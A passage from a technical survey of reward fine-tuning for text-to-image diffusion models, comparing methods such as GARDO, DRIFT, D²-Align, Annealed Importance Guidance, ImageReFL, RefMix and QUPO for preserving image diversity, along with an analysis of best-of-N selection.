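Liu and colleagues trained the same base model with GRPO on two preference rewards, which the trace doesn't cover. DreamSim diversity fell from 0.647 to 0.376 with PickScore and to 0.387 with HPSv2. The absolute values differ from Passaro and colleagues' because the two groups measured diversity differently, but the relative loss of about 40% is close to that of the GenEval runs.

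### Penalising a tenth of the images

An ordinary KL penalty slows down learning on every image, including those whose scores are accurate. GARDO (gated and adaptive regularization with diversity-aware optimization), a method from He and colleagues, applies the penalty only to images whose scores look suspicious. For each image, it computes the share of the batch that the image outscores under the trained reward, and the average share it outscores under two other scorers, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. A large gap between the two suggests that the image exploits the trained reward. GARDO starts by penalising the 10% of images with the largest gaps and adjusts that percentage during training.

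GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator after at most 100 steps. This keeps the penalty from halting progress, but the penalty no longer keeps the generator close to the original base model. If every stage reached its optimum, 20 resets would multiply the reward weight by 20 relative to that base model, for the same reason that repeated selection by reward compounds in importance fine-tuning.

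To encourage diversity, the last part of GARDO multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with features from the image encoder DINOv3. Good images that are unusual therefore count for more than good images with near copies. Negative advantages stay the same, so bad images are not rewarded for being unusual. As written, the formula also shrinks positive advantages, because these distances are usually well below 1, and this shifts training towards avoiding bad images.

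The table shows results for GenEval training. He and colleagues measured HPSv3 and diversity on DrawBench with four images per prompt. Diversity is the average DINOv3 distance, multiplied by 100. An infinite β means no penalty.

| Training | Reward weight β | Steps | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Flow-GRPO | ∞ | 2,000 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
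| Flow-GRPO, penalty on every image | 100 | 2,000 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 25 | 2,000 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 25 | 2,000 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |
| DiffusionNFT | ∞ | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 | 11.8 |
| DiffusionNFT, penalty on every image | 25 | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 | 13.7 |
| GARDO with DiffusionNFT | 25 | 400 | 0.95 | 12.17 | 14.6 |

With Flow-GRPO, the ordinary penalty preserved nearly all of the diversity but lowered the GenEval score by 14 points at the same number of steps. GARDO avoided that drop, and its diversity exceeded the base model's. However, GARDO's diversity term rewards DINOv3 distance, the same measure used here, so this is not an independent measurement. With DiffusionNFT, GARDO improved HPSv3 considerably, but diversity stayed a third below the base model's. In Liu and colleagues' PickScore runs, which measured diversity with DreamSim,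 GARDO lost 31% of the base model's diversity and plain GRPO lost 42%.

The extra scorers and the encoder need only forward passes, and He and colleagues describe the scorers' overhead as negligible. They report no human ratings. A counting test suggests that the gated penalty also interferes less with learning. They trained on prompts for one to nine objects and tested on prompts for ten, which the base model drew correctly 1% of the time. Plain GRPO raised this to 28%, GRPO with a penalty at β = 25 to 9%, and GARDO to 38%.

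### Rewarding images for being different

DRIFT (diversity-incentivized reinforcement fine-tuning), from Liu and colleagues, rewards variety by giving each image a bonus based on its average squared DreamSim distance from the others in its group. DRIFT clips the bonus so that outliers don't dominate, and normalises it separately from the main reward before adding the two.

DRIFT makes two further changes to broaden the range of images the model generates during training. It produces 2G candidates per prompt and trains on G with similar scores, leaving out outliers whose extreme scores would sharpen the distribution. It also adds noise to the prompt's embedding during training, mostly in the early denoising steps, which determine the image's layout. Adding the noise only when sampling made no noticeable difference to diversity.

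DRIFT's bonus changes the optimal generator, although Liu and colleagues present a theorem that it does not. Their proof relies on potential-based reward shaping, where bonuses along a path cancel except at its two ends. The optimum stays the same only if the bonus at the end does not depend on which image the path reaches, but in DRIFT that bonus equals the diversity value of the finished image. If the bonus did not change the optimum, the best generator without a KL penalty would still repeat one image.

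The table gives their results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Recall measures how much of the base model's range of images the tuned model still covers.

| Model | PickScore, rescaled | DreamSim diversity | CLIP diversity | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.173 | 0.647 | 0.213 | 1.00 |
| GRPO | 0.735 | 0.376 | 0.097 | 0.07 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.741 | 0.401 | 0.109 | 0.08 |
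| GARDO | 0.854 | 0.444 | 0.118 | 0.14 |
| DRIFT | 0.913 | 0.469 | 0.124 | 0.17 |

DRIFT did best among the trained models on every measure, but it still lost 42% of the CLIP diversity. The loss in recall was larger, and even DRIFT covered only 17% of the base model's range. The average distances may have hidden this loss because the models still produced a few distinct kinds of picture.

DRIFT ended with a much higher PickScore than GRPO, which is surprising because GRPO optimised PickScore alone, while DRIFT optimises PickScore and diversity together. The gap was larger on Stable Diffusion 1.5, at 0.919 against 0.593. Better exploration may explain some of it, but the baselines probably also ended well below the PickScore they could have reached.

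DRIFT needs extra computation to keep its images varied. It doubles the number of images to sample, though not the number to train on, and has to compute DreamSim features for them. A large weight on the bonus also slowed the rise in PickScore.

Passaro and colleagues derive this kind of bonus from a general principle. They subtract from the average reward a penalty λR(p), where R measures a property of the whole distribution, such as how similar its images are to one another. To turn this into a reward for single images, they ask how R would change if the generator produced image x slightly more often. When R is average DreamSim similarity, the answer is DRIFT's bonus, up to a constant factor and before clipping. When R is the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between two distributions, it is

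bonus(x) = average of ‖x − x′‖^b over the generator's images x′ − average of ‖x − y‖^b over the base model's images y.

The first average rewards an image for being far from the generator's other images. The second penalises it for being far from the base model's images. If the two distributions are the same, the averages are equal and the bonus is zero for every image. The program compares latents directly, so this version needs no image encoder. It uses b = 1.75 and eight base images per prompt. A third version matches the mean and spread of image features between the tuned model and the base model.

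The next table compares methods at a GenEval score of about 0.95. Diversity is measured as DreamSim distance using the OpenCLIP branch, which none of the bonuses used in training. The penalty weight is inversely related to β, so a higher weight keeps RAM closer to the base model. The speeds of Flow-GRPO's competitors are based partly on figures from their developers.

| Method | Diversity, GenEval prompts | Diversity, DrawBench | Speed relative to Flow-GRPO |
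|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.302 | 0.274 | – |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.155 | 0.189 | 1 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.109 | 0.143 | 24 |
| RAM, penalty weight 1 | 0.163 | 0.193 | 52 |
| RAM, penalty weight 2 | 0.170 | 0.208 | 57 |
| RAM, penalty weight 3 | 0.184 | 0.214 | 44 |
| RAM, weight 2, with discrepancy bonus | 0.200 | 0.224 | 41 |
| RAM, weight 2, with feature-matching bonus | 0.199 | 0.231 | 36 |
| RAM, weight 2, with DreamSim bonus | 0.218 | 0.233 | 40 |

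Each increase in the ordinary penalty preserved a little more diversity, but only up to a limit. At a weight of 4, no training length reached 0.95 in all three runs, and the GenEval score began to fall after 170 to 240 steps. The bonuses preserved more diversity without lowering the GenEval score, but the DreamSim bonus recovered only about a third of the diversity that RAM had lost at the same penalty weight.

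The bonuses add 3% to 9% to the time per step. They also slow learning, so reaching 0.95 took 40% to 60% longer than with the penalty alone at weight 2. The discrepancy bonus took only 7% longer than the penalty alone at weight 3 and kept 9% more variety on the GenEval prompts.

Results on the text reward were similar, except that ImageReward fell along with diversity when RAM used a weak penalty. Diversity on the text prompts dropped from 0.258 to 0.128, and ImageReward from 1.00 to 0.55. Per-image scores can therefore show damage to individual pictures, even though they don't measure repetition across pictures. With a stronger penalty and the DreamSim bonus, diversity was 0.224 and ImageReward was 1.01. These are all automatic measurements, so they don't establish how much of the remaining difference people would notice.

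### Correcting the reward model

The fixes described so far do not change the preference score. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the loss of diversity to a bias in the reward model. HPSv2.1 gives higher scores to smooth, glossy pictures, so a generator trained on it drifts towards that one style regardless of the prompt, which they call preference mode collapse. When they added the word "realistic" to the prompt given to the reward model, a glossy image lost some of its inflated score.

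Their method, D²-Align, learns such a correction as a vector b that it adds to the reward model's text embedding e. With the generator frozen, the program first adjusts b for 3,000 steps. It then freezes b and trains the generator for 20 steps on the corrected score, using the reward gradient. The corrected embedding is

e₋ + 1.5 (e₊ − e₋), where e₊ and e₋ are e + b and e − b rescaled to length one.

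Without the rescaling, this is e + 2b. The first stage chooses b to raise the scores of the frozen generator's images, so b should point roughly towards the average embedding of those images. If so, the correction partly works as a reward for staying near the base model's typical output, and D²-Align is more like a KL penalty than its description suggests.

Chen and colleagues tested it on FLUX.1-dev, not Stable Diffusion 3.5. They built a benchmark of 3,200 prompts for particular faces, art styles, numbers of objects, and lighting or colour. Most of its measures compare images across different prompts, so they test whether a model can still produce varied results when asked, rather than how much images for the same prompt differ. Style coverage compares the range of generated art styles with that of real paintings. The table shows models trained on HPSv2.1 alone.

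| Model | HPSv2.1 | Similarity between faces (lower is better) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO lost three quarters of the base model's style coverage. D²-Align exceeded the base model on all four measures, but its HPSv2.1 gain was 0.033, 42% smaller than Flow-GRPO's 0.057. The smaller gain is a drawback unless the difference reflects only superficial polish. The two methods were also compared at different reward levels. Flow-GRPO ran for 300 steps, and an earlier checkpoint would presumably have kept more variety.

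Human evaluators preferred D²-Align. In one study, 20 people compared images from the base model, D²-Align, SRPO, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, another method that applies GRPO to image generators. For each of 100 prompts, they chose the best of the five images without knowing which model had made which. They picked D²-Align's image 48.2% of the time overall, against 20% by chance, and 61.7% of the time for detail. In a second study, 20 evaluators judged which model best delivered the requested variety in 80 sets of images. For lighting and colour, they chose D²-Align in 33.7% of cases, the base model in 26.7% and Flow-GRPO in 7.7%. For art styles, the figures were 37.3%, 18.2% and 8.6%. People therefore noticed the collapse under Flow-GRPO and preferred the untrained model for variety, although the untrained model had a much lower HPSv2.1 score.

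The amount of computation required is harder to judge. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the generator needs only 20 updates, whereas Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO needed more than 250 to reach a similar level. That count excludes the first stage, which generates a new image at each of its 3,000 steps. However, this stage trains only one vector, which developers can reuse. Chen and colleagues also added their vector to DanceGRPO's reward and report a better balance between fidelity and diversity there too.

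## Combining the original and the tuned model at sampling time

All of those fixes are applied during training. A developer whose tuned model already produces too little variety can leave it unchanged and use the base model as well during sampling. Usually the base model runs the early denoising steps and the tuned model runs the late ones.

### What the early steps decide

As the AlignProp experiments suggested, early steps mainly control content and late steps control fine detail. According to *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium determines the composition, rough geometry and identity of the objects while the latent is still mostly noise. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) reports the same pattern for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, whose early predictions of the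 final image already show its layout and objects.

A one-dimensional example helps to explain this. Suppose a prompt has two equally common kinds of image, located at −1 and +1 on a line. In a rectified flow, the probability that a latent z_t came from the kind at +1 is

1 / (1 + exp(−2(1 − t) z_t / t²)).

At t = 0.9, this probability is only 56% for a latent with value 0.9, so the latent could still become either kind. The probability is 88% for a latent with value 0.5 at t = 0.5, and the outcome is practically certain for a latent with value 0.8 at t = 0.2. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which repeated sampling from a very noisy latent reached both kinds, while sampling from a cleaner one reached only one.

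A tuned model that favours one composition can pull nearly every image towards it in the first sampling steps, but not in the last ones.

### Annealed Importance Guidance

Jena and colleagues use this in Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), which mixes the two models' noise predictions at every step:

ε̂ = γ(t) · ε_base(x_t, t, c) + (1 − γ(t)) · ε_tuned(x_t, t, c), with γ(t) = 1 − (1 − t/T)^p.

The base model has full weight at the start, when t = T, and none at the end. Jena and colleagues tried values of p from 1 to 5. The base model's weight falls to half after 50% of the steps for p = 1, 71% for p = 2 and 87% for p = 5.

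The formula comes from multiplying p_base^γ by p_tuned^(1−γ) at each noise level. A noise prediction is proportional to the gradient of a log-density, so multiplying the densities this way means taking a weighted average of the predictions. However, the products at different noise levels generally aren't noised versions of the same image distribution, so there is no simple formula for the distribution of the finished images.

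A constant mixing weight is easier to interpret. Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Blend*, use (1 − λ) · base + λ · tuned at every step. If the tuned model samples the reward-tilted distribution with weight β, it differs from the base model by the gradient of

log E[exp(βr)] = β E[r] + β² Var[r]/2 + …,

where the average runs over the images that the base model could still reach from x_t. The first term is proportional to β, so multiplying the difference by λ gives roughly the model for weight λβ. The approximation is best late in sampling, when the latent nearly determines the reward. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned with DPOK, the mixed models' average ImageReward score closely followed that of models retrained at each strength. This method adjusts the overall strength of tuning but gives no special protection to the early steps.

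To test AIG, Jena and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and XL with DRaFT-1 on PickScore or HPSv2. For comparison, they scaled down the LoRA weights after training, and trained models with a KL penalty at eight reward weights β between 0.02 and 10. Each penalised run took 32 GPU-hours on H100s, so the eight runs for one curve took 256 GPU-hours. AIG needs only one tuned model, with which the user can try different values of p.

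The paper measured variety by generating 50 images for each of 40 prompts and comparing them with the base model's images, using the Fréchet inception distance, recall, and a distance that compares only how widely the two sets spread. In plots of reward against these measures, AIG gave the best trade-off for both base models trained on PickScore. Its advantage was smaller after training on HPSv2. LoRA scaling mostly did better than the KL penalty on PickScore, and worse on HPSv2.

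Jena and colleagues criticise KL penalties for constraining every sampling step equally, but they backpropagated gradients from their own KL penalty only through the final step. This puts the penalty at a disadvantage, as in the original DRaFT experiments.

In a user study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes on sets of nine images. They preferred AIG to unpenalised DRaFT for diversity and quality, with no loss of fidelity to the prompt. The study did not include the penalised models.

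AIG does not prevent reward hacking through texture and colour, because the tuned model still controls the last steps. Reward training made images more cartoonish even when the prompt asked for a photo. AIG kept more of this style than LoRA scaling did and had lower CLIP similarity on photo prompts. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion with DRaFT+*, a tutorial for its training software, includes AIG as a sampling option.

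### Switching from one model to the other

Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025), in *ImageReFL*, replace the gradual mix with a single switch, which they call combined generation:

ε̂ = ε_base for t > T′, and ε_tuned for t ≤ T′.

T′ is the number of sampling steps that use the tuned model. The tested values, out of 40 total steps, were 37, 35, 33, 30, 25, 20, 15, 8 and 5. Using the tuned model for more steps generally raised quality scores and reduced diversity.

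A model tuned by ordinary ReFL had to run at least half the sampling steps to produce high-quality images. ReFL generates every training image from pure noise with the model being tuned, so training can raise the reward by changing the early steps. The model never trains on latents that the base model has partly denoised.

ImageReFL instead trains the model to improve partly noised photographs. Each update works as follows:

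1. Take a captioned photograph from MS-COCO and add noise up to level t′.
2. Denoise it with the tuned model to a level near the end, then send the reward gradient back through one network call, as in ReFL.
3. Add the ordinary denoising loss for the noised photograph.

Every fourth update is an ordinary ReFL update from pure noise. Sorokin and colleagues added these updates and the denoising loss because the model overfitted badly when trained on the photographs with the reward alone. On one 80 GB A100, training took about 9 hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 40 hours for XL, the same as ReFL.

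The table gives results after training on HPSv2.1, with five images for each of 400 prompts. The AIG rows give results from mixing the base model with the ReFL model.

| Method | Base steps / tuned steps | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | DINO diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable Diffusion 1.5** | | | | | |
| ReFL | 0 / 40 | 37.80 | 22.07 | 1.163 | 0.172 |
| ReFL with AIG | Mixed | 36.07 | 21.89 | 1.024 | 0.231 |
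| ReFL with switch | 10 / 30 | 36.83 | 22.00 | 1.070 | 0.220 |
| ImageReFL | 30 / 10 | 37.00 | 22.05 | 1.178 | 0.220 |
| **Stable Diffusion XL** | | | | | |
| ReFL | 0 / 40 | 39.31 | 22.96 | 1.475 | 0.153 |
| ReFL with AIG | Mixed | 37.48 | 23.00 | 1.295 | 0.233 |
| ReFL with switch | 20 / 20 | 37.02 | 23.25 | 1.445 | 0.232 |
| ImageReFL | 35 / 5 | 37.00 | 23.54 | 1.519 | 0.212 |

On Stable Diffusion XL, ImageReFL used the tuned model for only five steps and produced images 38% more diverse than ReFL's. It scored 2.3 points lower than ReFL on HPSv2.1, the training reward, but higher on PickScore and ImageReward, so part of ReFL's lead on HPSv2.1 was probably over-optimisation. With PickScore as the training reward, ImageReFL was again more diverse (0.209, against 0.122 for ReFL), and its PickScore was only 0.11 lower.

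Most of the gain in diversity comes from the switch itself. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary ReFL with a switch matched ImageReFL's diversity, though its ImageReward score was 0.11 lower. On XL, ImageReFL had the higher reward and ordinary ReFL with a switch had the higher diversity, so they may be different points on the same trade-off between reward and diversity. AIG is reported at only one setting, chosen to match ImageReFL's diversity. It was somewhat more diverse than ImageReFL, which may account for part of its lower reward.

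The base model's steps used the usual guidance scale, while the tuned model's steps used no guidance because the tuned models worked best without it. Using the base model for some steps therefore added guidance as well as variety, which may help explain why CLIPScore on Stable Diffusion XL rose from 32.0 for ReFL to 33.6 for ImageReFL. The published comparison has no scores for the base model alone, so it does not show how much of the original variety was still missing.

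Twenty people also compared ImageReFL with ReFL, casting 4,800 votes. The table gives ImageReFL's win rates in percent.

| Question | SD 1.5, HPSv2.1 | SD 1.5, PickScore | SDXL, HPSv2.1 | SDXL, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More diverse | 74.0 | 74.1 | 68.5 | 77.3 |
| Closer to the prompt | 51.8 | 56.5 | 70.7 | 60.8 |
| More attractive | 45.9 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 68.8 |

People clearly saw the difference in variety, and ReFL was ahead on attractiveness in only one of the four settings. The study did not test ordinary ReFL with a switch, so it can't separate the effect of the new training from that of the switch.

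### Using the switch during reinforcement learning

*RefMix* (Kim, Simon and colleagues, 2026) applies the switch to online training of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For 18 of the 24 training images per prompt, the base model runs about the first 10% of the steps and the model being trained runs the rest. The model being trained generates the other six images alone. The reward and the loss stay the same. The base model also runs the first 10% of steps when a user generates an image.

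To separate the effects of training and sampling, Kim and colleagues varied the base model's share of the sampling steps from 0 to 25% in trained DiffusionNFT models. A larger share generally increased diversity and lowered the reward, with or without RefMix training. They then compared the models at the reward that the model trained without RefMix reached with no base-model steps. At that reward, the RefMix model had 12% more DINO diversity than the other model for PickScore, 44% more for GenEval and 40% more for the text reward.

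When Kim and colleagues sampled from the RefMix model without any base steps, its images were less diverse on GenEval than the ordinary model's (0.076 versus 0.100), though its GenEval score was higher (0.769 versus 0.718). The training seems mainly to make the model better at finishing images that the base model starts, much as ImageReFL does. Some ordinary images are still necessary, since the GenEval score fell to 0.586 when the base model started all 24.

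Even a few base steps make a difference. Pure noise contains no information about the image, so an ideal network's first prediction always points towards the average image for the prompt. Replacing only the first tuned step with a base step therefore shifts every latent by the same amount. The shift adds no variety by itself, but the later steps can turn it into different layouts.

Running a few sampling steps with the original model does not always restore diversity. On the video generator Wan2.1, training on PickScore cut DINO diversity from 0.202 to 0.086 both with and without RefMix, although PickScore was slightly higher with RefMix.

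### Memory and sampling time

Sorokin and colleagues trained all the denoiser's weights, so their sampler needs two complete sets. They call this a primary limitation. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the second set takes another 3.2 GB at full precision. A program could hold one set on the GPU at a time and swap them at step T′, but loading weights for every batch would slow sampling. Swapping is impractical for AIG, which uses both models throughout.

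LoRA nearly eliminates this cost, because switching it off restores the base model. Kim and colleagues and Jena and colleagues both trained with LoRA.

Switching between the models during sampling requires no extra model evaluations, because only one model runs at each step. In ImageReFL, only the base model's steps use guidance, which requires two network calls per step. ImageReFL therefore uses 70 calls per image on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 75 on XL, compared with 40 for plain ReFL and 80 for the guided base model.

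AIG evaluates both models at each step, which roughly doubles the sampling time. When Cheng and colleagues mixed two tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image took 11.1 seconds instead of 5.5. Picking one LoRA adapter at random for each step, with probabilities equal to the mixing weights, took 5.6 seconds and gave similar rewards. This shortcut should also work for AIG, whose weights always lie between 0 and 1. Cheng and colleagues rule it out for mixing with the base model because a weight can be negative, but that happens only when λ is above 1.

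### Rewards that depend on layout

Starting with the base model preserves its layouts, good or bad. Even ideal tuning of the remaining steps can only shift the images toward higher reward separately for each latent at the switch, without changing how often each latent occurs. This is the same bias that Adjoint Matching has to remove for the starting noise.

Suppose the base model draws the requested number of dogs in 30% of images, a correct count adds 1 to the reward, and β = 3. Under the reward-tilted distribution, 90% of images have the right count. If the number of dogs is already fixed when sampling switches from the base model to the tuned one, only 30% of the combined model's images have the right count.

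Jena and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that AIG assumes each kind of image the base model produces has a high-reward version nearby. This is usually true for style but may not be for counts, positions or attributes, and AIG did not significantly improve fidelity to the prompt.

Switching early to the tuned model can avoid much of the problem. With RAM as the training method, RefMix raised the score on GenEval, which tests objects, counts and positions, from 0.822 to 0.837, and raised diversity from 0.059 to 0.101. With advantage weighted matching, the GenEval score fell slightly, from 0.815 to 0.799. Using the base model for four of the 40 steps evidently leaves the tuned model enough steps to correct the objects.

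If the base model rarely produces a suitable layout, training has to change the early steps. In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) first update a few early steps and add more as training proceeds. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, their method achieved higher CLIP similarity to the prompt than DDPO at the same diversity. They also argue that training only the late steps can harm diversity. But their theorem on early and late steps shows only that updates spread over all steps move the finished image further than the same number of late updates, and a larger change does not necessarily mean more variety.

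P-GRAFT, from *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, reverses the usual division. According to Kim and colleagues, it tunes the early steps and leaves the late ones to the base model. This should suit rewards for counts or positions, and it gives the tuned model less opportunity to exploit the reward through texture.

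## Choosing the best of many images instead of training

Best-of-N works with the base model alone, whereas the samplers in the previous section still need a tuned model. A program generates N images for the prompt, a scorer called the picker ranks them, and the user gets the top one. No weights change, so the method needs no memory for gradients, optimiser averages or stored activations. The program can generate the images one after another, which keeps peak memory close to that of ordinary sampling, but each request then takes about N times as much computation as generating a single image.

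### How far selection moves the output

Best-of-N returns an image x only if the other N − 1 images all score lower. Let u be the share of the base model's images for the prompt that score below x. The chance that N − 1 independent images all do so is u^{N−1}, and any of the N draws could be x. If no two images tie, the selected images therefore have the distribution

p_N(x | c) = N · u^{N−1} · p_base(x | c).

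For images straight from the base model, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For selected images it has density N u^{N−1}, and the average of log u is −1/N. The KL divergence from the base model is therefore

KL(p_N ‖ p_base) = E[log N + (N − 1) log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N.

This number depends only on N, whatever the prompt or the picker, but the gain in score also depends on how the scores are distributed. The table assumes normal scores and compares best-of-N with the reward-tilted distribution, which gains √(2 KL) standard deviations by the earlier calculation.

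| N | KL from base model (nats) | Gain from best-of-N (standard deviations) | Gain from exact tilting at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 |

Selection gets more than 90% of the gain possible at its distance from the base model, but larger gains require many more images. Quadrupling the number of images from 16 to 64 adds 0.58 standard deviations to the score. Matching a tuned model whose mean score has risen by two standard deviations takes about 27 images, and matching a rise of three takes roughly 440.

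The divergence from the base model is smaller when images tie. If the score only records whether an image is correct, and 30% of the base model's images are correct, best-of-16 returns a correct image 99.7% of the time with a KL divergence of 1.18 nats. Correct images keep their original proportions relative to one another. Because the score has only two possible values, the result is exactly a reward-tilted distribution with β = 6.6.

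### When the picker is wrong

These gains are in the picker's score. If score and true quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ, selection improves quality by ρ times as many standard deviations as it improves the score. With ρ = 0.5, the gain of 1.77 standard deviations in score at N = 16 becomes a gain of 0.88 in quality. Under joint normality, a larger N always improves quality a little. Quality can fall with N only if the relationship breaks down among the highest scores, for instance because a few bad images get very high scores and a larger N is more likely to include them.

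An early study of this over-optimisation, *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024), chose the best of 16, 64 and 256 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The images chosen using BLIP-2, an image–text model not trained on preferences, got worse as the number of candidates grew. Images chosen using ImageReward and PickScore were generally better, although some of the ImageReward choices showed objects that were only partly visible. The evidence for the decline is a set of example pictures.

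The same study measured how often each scorer ranked a correct image above an incorrect one for the same prompt. For prompts that name two objects, BLIP-2 did so 61% of the time, ImageReward 77% and PickScore 79%. For prompts that specify a number of objects, the figures were 57%, 66% and 73%. Kim and colleagues improved the ranking by also scoring each image against similar but wrong prompts, such as "three dogs" when the user asked for two, and lowering its score if a wrong prompt fitted nearly as well. Together with averaging over ImageReward and PickScore, this raised accuracy to 84% for two-object prompts and 81% for prompts that specify a number.

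### Whether a tuned model stays ahead

A developer can also apply best-of-N to a tuned model, so training is worthwhile only if the best of N tuned images beats the best of N base images. A higher average score doesn't guarantee that. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, work out when a higher average does carry over to the best of N.

Let Q(u) be the score that a share u of a model's images fall below, so that Q(0.5) is the median. Let ΔQ(u) be the tuned model's value minus the base model's, averaged over prompts. The tuned model's lead at N images is

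A_N = ∫ ΔQ(u) · N u^{N−1} du, with u from 0 to 1.

This follows because the best of N images has rank u with density N u^{N−1}, as above, and Q converts that rank into a score. At N = 1, all ranks count equally and the lead is the difference in mean score. At N = 16, half the weight falls on the top 4.2% of images, and at N = 128, half falls on the top 0.5%.

Suppose training raises the lowest 90% of scores by 0.1 and lowers the top 10% by 0.1. With one image from each model, the tuned model scores 0.08 higher on average. With the best of seven images from each, it scores slightly lower than the original model, and with the best of 16 it scores 0.06 lower.

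Wang and Ying generated 128 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and with versions tuned by Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT and related methods. They took the highest score in each possible subset of N images and averaged these scores. The same metric chose the images and measured the results, so the scores show what selection would achieve if it always agreed with the evaluation. All test prompts were new to the models.

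The gains from training on PickScore stayed roughly the same from N = 1 to N = 128 on Parti Prompts, a separate prompt collection, when HPSv2 was used both to pick the images and to score them. This happened because scores had risen by a similar amount at nearly every rank, as one would expect if training adds the same polish to almost every image. The result does not show that people would see the same gains, since PickScore and HPSv2 may reward some of the same superficial features.

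For text rendering, the gains from tuning shrank as N grew. The test used 800 prompts whose requested text averaged 36 characters, about twice the length in training. The tuned models stayed ahead at every N, but the base model's best image came closer to the maximum score of 1 as N increased.

The models were trained on GenEval, and their gains in composition reversed on GenEval2, a harder test in which a vision-language model answers questions about each object, attribute, relation and count. An image's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right answers, so one missing element lowers it sharply. GRPO-Guard is a variant of Flow-GRPO with a modified clipping rule.

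| Model | Guidance scale | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.5 | 0.180 | 0.498 | 0.630 | 0.685 |
| Flow-GRPO, public version | 4.5 | 0.235 | 0.507 | 0.619 | 0.666 |
| GRPO-Guard | 4.5 | 0.240 | 0.488 | 0.597 | 0.644 |
| Base model | 1.0 | 0.100 | 0.405 | 0.549 | 0.606 |
| DiffusionNFT | 1.0 | 0.183 | 0.415 | 0.517 | 0.561 |
| Advantage weighted matching | 1.0 | 0.204 | 0.439 | 0.538 | 0.581 |

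Each tuned model scores higher than the base model at the same guidance scale when there are few images to choose from, but lower when there are many. The public Flow-GRPO model loses its lead between 16 and 32 images. Sampling with guidance takes two network calls per step, so a guided base model generates half as many images as DiffusionNFT with the same computation. Even so, the best of 64 guided images scores 0.630, compared with 0.561 for the best of 128 from DiffusionNFT. With 8 guided images and 16 from DiffusionNFT, the scores are about equal, at 0.419 and 0.415.

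The loss was clearest for prompts with nine or ten elements. Training barely changed the average score on these prompts, and every tuned model scored below the base model at N = 128. The base model occasionally gets such a prompt right, and training seems to have made some of these successes less frequent.

Stopping training earlier did not keep the fine-tuned models ahead of the base model. Checkpoints of Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard with a GenEval score of 0.88 fell behind it with only four images to choose from. The reversal also appeared when one vision-language model picked the images and another judged them.

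### Training for the best of several images

Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average score of single images. QUPO (quantile utility policy optimization), from Wang and Ying, maximises a weighted sum of best-of-k scores:

J = Σ_k k^α · B_k, with k from 1 to K,

where B_k is the expected score of the best of k images. Their main run used K = 16 and α = −0.5, which gives smaller k more weight.

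To turn this into a training signal, the program uses the group of images that Flow-GRPO already generates for each prompt. For each image and each k, it computes the average best score of the subsets of size k that include the image and subtracts the average for those that leave it out. For three images with scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the differences at k = 1 are −0.45, 0 and 0.45, which are the leave-one-out advantages that LOOP uses. At k = 2 they are −0.15, −0.15 and 0.30. The middle image gets the same value as the worst because neither improves a set that contains the best one.

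The final advantage is the sum of these differences over k, each multiplied by k · k^α. Sorting the scores once avoids listing the subsets. QUPO changes nothing else in Flow-GRPO, so it needs no extra images and almost no extra memory.

| GenEval2 score | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.180 | 0.498 | 0.685 |
| Flow-GRPO, same training budget as QUPO | 0.219 | 0.479 | 0.647 |
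| QUPO, K = 1 | 0.207 | 0.501 | 0.673 |
| QUPO, best-of-16 term only | 0.191 | 0.513 | 0.695 |
| QUPO, K = 16 | 0.229 | 0.533 | 0.700 |

With K = 1, QUPO reduces to ordinary reward maximisation without Flow-GRPO's division by the standard deviation. This version still falls behind the base model at N = 128 images, so the division isn't the main cause of the shortfall. Full QUPO stays ahead of the base model throughout, though by only 0.015 at N = 128. On ConceptMix, another composition test, it leads by 0.002 at N = 128, while Flow-GRPO trails the base model by 0.031.

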